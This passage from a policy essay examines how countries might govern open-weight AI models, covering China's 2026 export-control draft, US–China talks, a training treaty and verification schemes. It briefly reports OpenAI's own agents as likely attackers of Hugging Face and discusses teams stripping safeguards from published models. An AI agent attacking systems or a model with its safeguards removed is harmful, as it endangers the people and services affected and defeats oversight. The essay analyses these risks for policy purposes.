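In the second case, the lenient country has a tenth of the teams but produces about two-thirds of the unsafe releases that get through. The other nine countries still cut the risk by more than half, so they have good reason to act without waiting for the lenient one. They lose most of that benefit if teams move there. A company with its own data centre can't easily move, but a team that rents chips over the internet only has to relocate a few people and their laptops.

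### Countries that cannot enforce, and countries that will not

In May 2000 a computer worm called ILOVEYOU spread from the Philippines to millions of machines around the world. Investigators identified a suspect, Onel de Guzman, but prosecutors had to drop the charges because the Philippines had no law against releasing malicious software. The country passed one within weeks, too late to apply to him. Other countries could not try him either, since extradition usually requires the act to be a crime in both countries.

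The same obstacle would protect most teams that publish an unsafe model. The fifteen people in the earlier example would break none of the main AI laws, so a country harmed by their model would have little basis for demanding their extradition. Training for investigators, draft legislation and money for a computer crime unit could help a government that wants to act but can't.

That kind of help is useless where the government doesn't want to act. Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens, and ransomware gangs have worked there for years with little trouble as long as they attacked foreigners. In January 2022, after requests from Washington, Russia's security service arrested suspected members of one such gang, REvil, so it was evidently able to find them once the government chose to act. Other countries can only change a government's decision by offering it something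 in return or by penalizing it for refusing.

A government may also allow a release because it expects the benefits to outweigh the harm, or because open models help its companies win customers. China has encouraged open models for both reasons but has recently begun to restrict them.

### China's support for open models

In July 2026 President Xi Jinping urged the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". He also called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI secure. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Washington security policy think tank CNAS, argues that these aims will become harder to reconcile as Chinese models approach the frontier. Nine days before the speech, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models.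 One option was to forbid public release altogether.

Chinese experts had raised the danger earlier. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under China's internet regulator published in September 2025. The framework covers the abuse of open models, loss of control, and help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It isn't binding, but Sheehan and Singer think it may preview technical standards and perhaps regulations.

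Companies have since become more cautious, as DeepSeek did with its release policy. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, and that Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. They link both decisions to government pressure. Alibaba also had a commercial reason, since people who can't download a model have to pay for access to it.

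### The export proposal of October 2026

On 16 October, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list. Exporters could not send some of them abroad at all and would need a licence for the others. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's English account of the draft, the outright ban would cover AI that writes malicious code, evades detection and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. A licence would be necessary for the weights, source code and design of any model that meets at least one of these tests:

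- its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP;
- it has at least 2 trillion weights;
- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

The size test matters most at present. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no published Chinese model above the compute threshold as of 20 October. The largest training run used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the limit. But Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two Alibaba models each had more than 2 trillion weights. A developer could avoid the size test by building a slightly smaller model. The ranking test is vaguer, because the draft names no ranking body and counts popularity and training efficiency as well as ability.

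These rules would still allow open release. The ministry said that technology already in the public domain would be exempt and that companies publishing open models could get automatic licences. *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a report in the state newspaper Global Times, explains that exports under these licences could go ahead as soon as the company registered them. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, although a Chinese company using its own overseas cloud could qualify for an automatic licence.

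Much depends on whether officials ever refuse an automatic licence. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, asks whether the system will be little more than paperwork or will give Beijing a new way to control open models. The first evidence suggests paperwork. A temporary duty to register exports took effect on the day of the announcement. According to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, an account run by the state broadcaster reported within a week that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed their open releases. But both are prominent companies that want good relations with the government, and officials may treat a more dangerous model differently. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS saw the draft as a sign that Beijing might be moving away from its long-standing support for open weights.

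The ministry gave safety as a reason for the rules. A spokesperson warned that non-state actors could use AI-written malicious code against China and "the shared security of humanity", in Global Times' translation, which is close to the worry about rogue teams. Other parts of the draft look more like trade policy, and ChinaTalk thinks the rules on frontier models and chip designs mainly protect Chinese intellectual property. It also points out that companies have a reason to release large models before the rules become final, because models that are already public would be exempt. The consultation closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal on 3 December.

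If the fifteen people lived in China, they would probably not need a licence for their adapted model. The open model they started from took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and their fine-tuning added 2 × 10²³, which together is about a twentieth of the compute limit, and the result would be unlikely to rank in any top ten. The ban on malicious code tools would be more relevant because it depends on what the technology can do and covers developers of any size. However, exporters have to judge for themselves whether the rules cover them. An under-resourced team might get this wrong, and a rogue team would not register. Once a rogue team had put its tool online, the exemption for public technology might let others share it legally.

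### American pressure and the US–China talks

American policy towards Chinese AI has relied mostly on pressure. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation in July. On 16 November the Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A lead gives defenders better tools, but it doesn't stop anyone from publishing a dangerous model.

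The pressure also makes cooperation harder. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) notes that American AI companies want Washington to regulate Chinese distillation of their models. When Washington also asks Beijing to restrain open releases on safety grounds, Chinese officials may suspect it of protecting those companies from cheap competition.

Still, on 25 September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next round would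 take place by November. Bessent later said the aims included sharing good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. The same day, Trump told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The two were due to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

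An incident channel could help with a small team if someone notices the danger quickly. Suppose Chinese testers discovered that a newly published model was very good at attacking hospital software. A warning that day could give American hospitals a head start on criminals who had not yet tried the model. If nobody tested the model, the warning would come much later. OpenAI took a week to identify even its own agents as the likely attackers of Hugging Face. Shared testing methods may therefore be more useful than the channel. They would also make it harder for a developer to dismiss a bad result from the other country as politics.

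### Keeping dangerous models and chips from terrorists

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rival powers can cooperate against terrorists even while they compete, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. Under their nonproliferation plan, governments would track advanced chips and stop smuggling, and developers would protect their models' weights against theft and build in safeguards.

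Chip records might expose a missing shipment of 256 chips, the number the fifteen people used for 26 days, but they would show nothing unusual if the team rented the chips from a legitimate provider. The strategy would do more to stop a small team by preventing it from obtaining a dangerous model that it could adapt. That requires every frontier developer in every country to guard such models and not publish them.

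This plan would cost less than a halt to AI development, but laboratories would need far stricter security, and governments would have to inspect chip buyers. China has reason to refuse, because the United States already uses chip controls to slow Chinese progress, and a system that reports the location of American chips could make those controls more effective. Countries that only import chips might also object to being watched by the countries that sell them.

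### A treaty that limits training

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues (2025), who work at MIRI, as Barnett does, propose something much stricter. The United States and China would lead a treaty that bans training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP or using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. Inspectors would monitor smaller runs down to 10²² FLOP. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a registered, monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training, which could otherwise make the limits useless.

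The fifteen people would break this treaty in two ways: their 2 × 10²³ FLOP is double the limit for further training, and they used 16 times the permitted number of unmonitored chips. With the permitted 16 H100s, the same work would take them about 14 months at V3's efficiency, and training a new model at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit would take almost six years. But nine chips are enough to run V3, so a small unmonitored team could still use a powerful existing model and remove its safeguards, which takes very little computing.

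The treaty would require very large sacrifices. It would have forbidden even V3, which took more than three times the permitted training compute, and it would stop companies from building better general models for medicine, science or anything else. A government that expects AI to bring it wealth or military power would have to give up those hopes and trust that its rivals were not cheating. Governments that think superintelligence is distant would see little reason to make these sacrifices. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and Trump's speech in Shenzhen supports this.

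### Checking that other countries comply

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) examines how countries could check each other's compliance with any rules they agree on, such as a requirement that developers assess a powerful model before deploying it widely. It describes six layers of verification. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes.

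The layers are largely independent, so a cheating government would have to defeat all of them. If each caught only half of all violations, together they would catch 98 per cent. But Baker and colleagues designed the system for projects that use thousands of advanced chips. The fifteen-person team's project would be too small for the chip-based layers to detect, which leaves those that rely on people. If each team member had a 2 per cent chance of reporting the project, the chance that at least one did would be about 26 per cent.

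Some of the technology still has to be built and tested against skilled attackers. Governments might refuse to let foreign devices into data centres that handle military secrets, and companies would worry about theft of their designs. Baker and colleagues want protections against such abuse and against the use of verification to concentrate power.

The table compares how the proposals would deal with different projects.

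| Project | Nonproliferation strategy | Training treaty | Six layers of verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing safeguards from a published model with eight chips | Would not notice | Would not notice | Would not notice, unless someone talked |
| The fifteen people's fine-tuning with 256 chips | Might notice if they smuggled the chips | Would forbid it and probably detect it | Might learn of it from a team member |
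| Training a model like V3 with 2,048 chips | Might notice the chips | Would forbid it and very probably detect it | Would probably detect it |

None of the proposals reliably catches the smallest projects, which are also the cheapest and easiest. Governments could make these projects less dangerous by preventing the publication of the most dangerous base models. The few governments whose companies can build such models would have to agree, which is easier to imagine than every country enforcing an agreement against every small team. Models that people have already downloaded would remain a problem.

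### Would restrictions harm poorer countries?

*The Open-Weight Paradox* opposes such restrictions, arguing that they would make poorer countries more dependent on foreign companies and push AI development into places where nobody supervises it.

A downloaded model can be valuable to a country with no frontier developer. A hospital can adapt the model to a local language, run it without sending patients' records abroad and keep using it whatever happens to its developer. A hosted service doesn't guarantee continued access, as foreign users of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models learned in June 2026. If official downloads disappeared, some users would probably turn to leaked or altered copies without documentation or security fixes, as Civitai's users did when they moved its banned image models to another site.

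China presents itself as the answer to this problem. Xi has warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices", and The Daily Jagran reports that he proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies. IT之家 reports that the October draft would also give members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, easier access to controlled technology. Restrictions by the United States and its allies alone might therefore send more countries to Chinese suppliers without making dangerous models scarcer.

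Open models can create dependence too. Lawfare compares them to the cheap telecoms equipment that China once supplied to developing countries. Ethiopia came to depend on its network, and needed years and a competing Chinese supplier to regain bargaining power. A downloaded model keeps working after its developer changes policy, but users still need chips, technical help and newer versions. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, notes that the October draft leaves Indian businesses unsure about future Chinese releases. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* warns that the Chinese government may stop supporting open models.

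Shared testing and supervised access could meet many of the same needs. Several countries could jointly run a centre that tests models in local languages, so that an under-resourced team in Nairobi or Dhaka wouldn't have to pay for its own evaluators. A national data centre could hold the weights of a more dangerous model, let universities and hospitals use and adapt it, and screen the training examples for attempts to remove its safeguards. Renting nine chips for a model of V3's size would cost about $197,000 a year at the price given earlier. Staff and extra chips for more users would add to this, but many poorer countries could afford it, especially with foreign aid.

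This would work only if the country were sure of keeping its access. If a foreign supplier could switch the model off, the hospital would be as dependent as before, so the national centre would need its own copy under a long-term guarantee. But each copy is another target for thieves. If 50 countries held one and each had a 1 per cent chance a year of losing it, the annual chance of at least one theft would be about 39 per cent. A government running its national centre could also use supervision as a tool of repression, by monitoring what journalists or opposition groups ask.

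Most users wouldn't need such a centre. A clinic that translates leaflets or summarises patients' notes has no use for a model that can break into a power company, and it could keep downloading ordinary open models. However, the general skills that help a model with the clinic's work also help it with hacking. Chinese developers are already trying to remove offensive cyber abilities while preserving the rest, but a determined team with the weights may be able to train those abilities back in.
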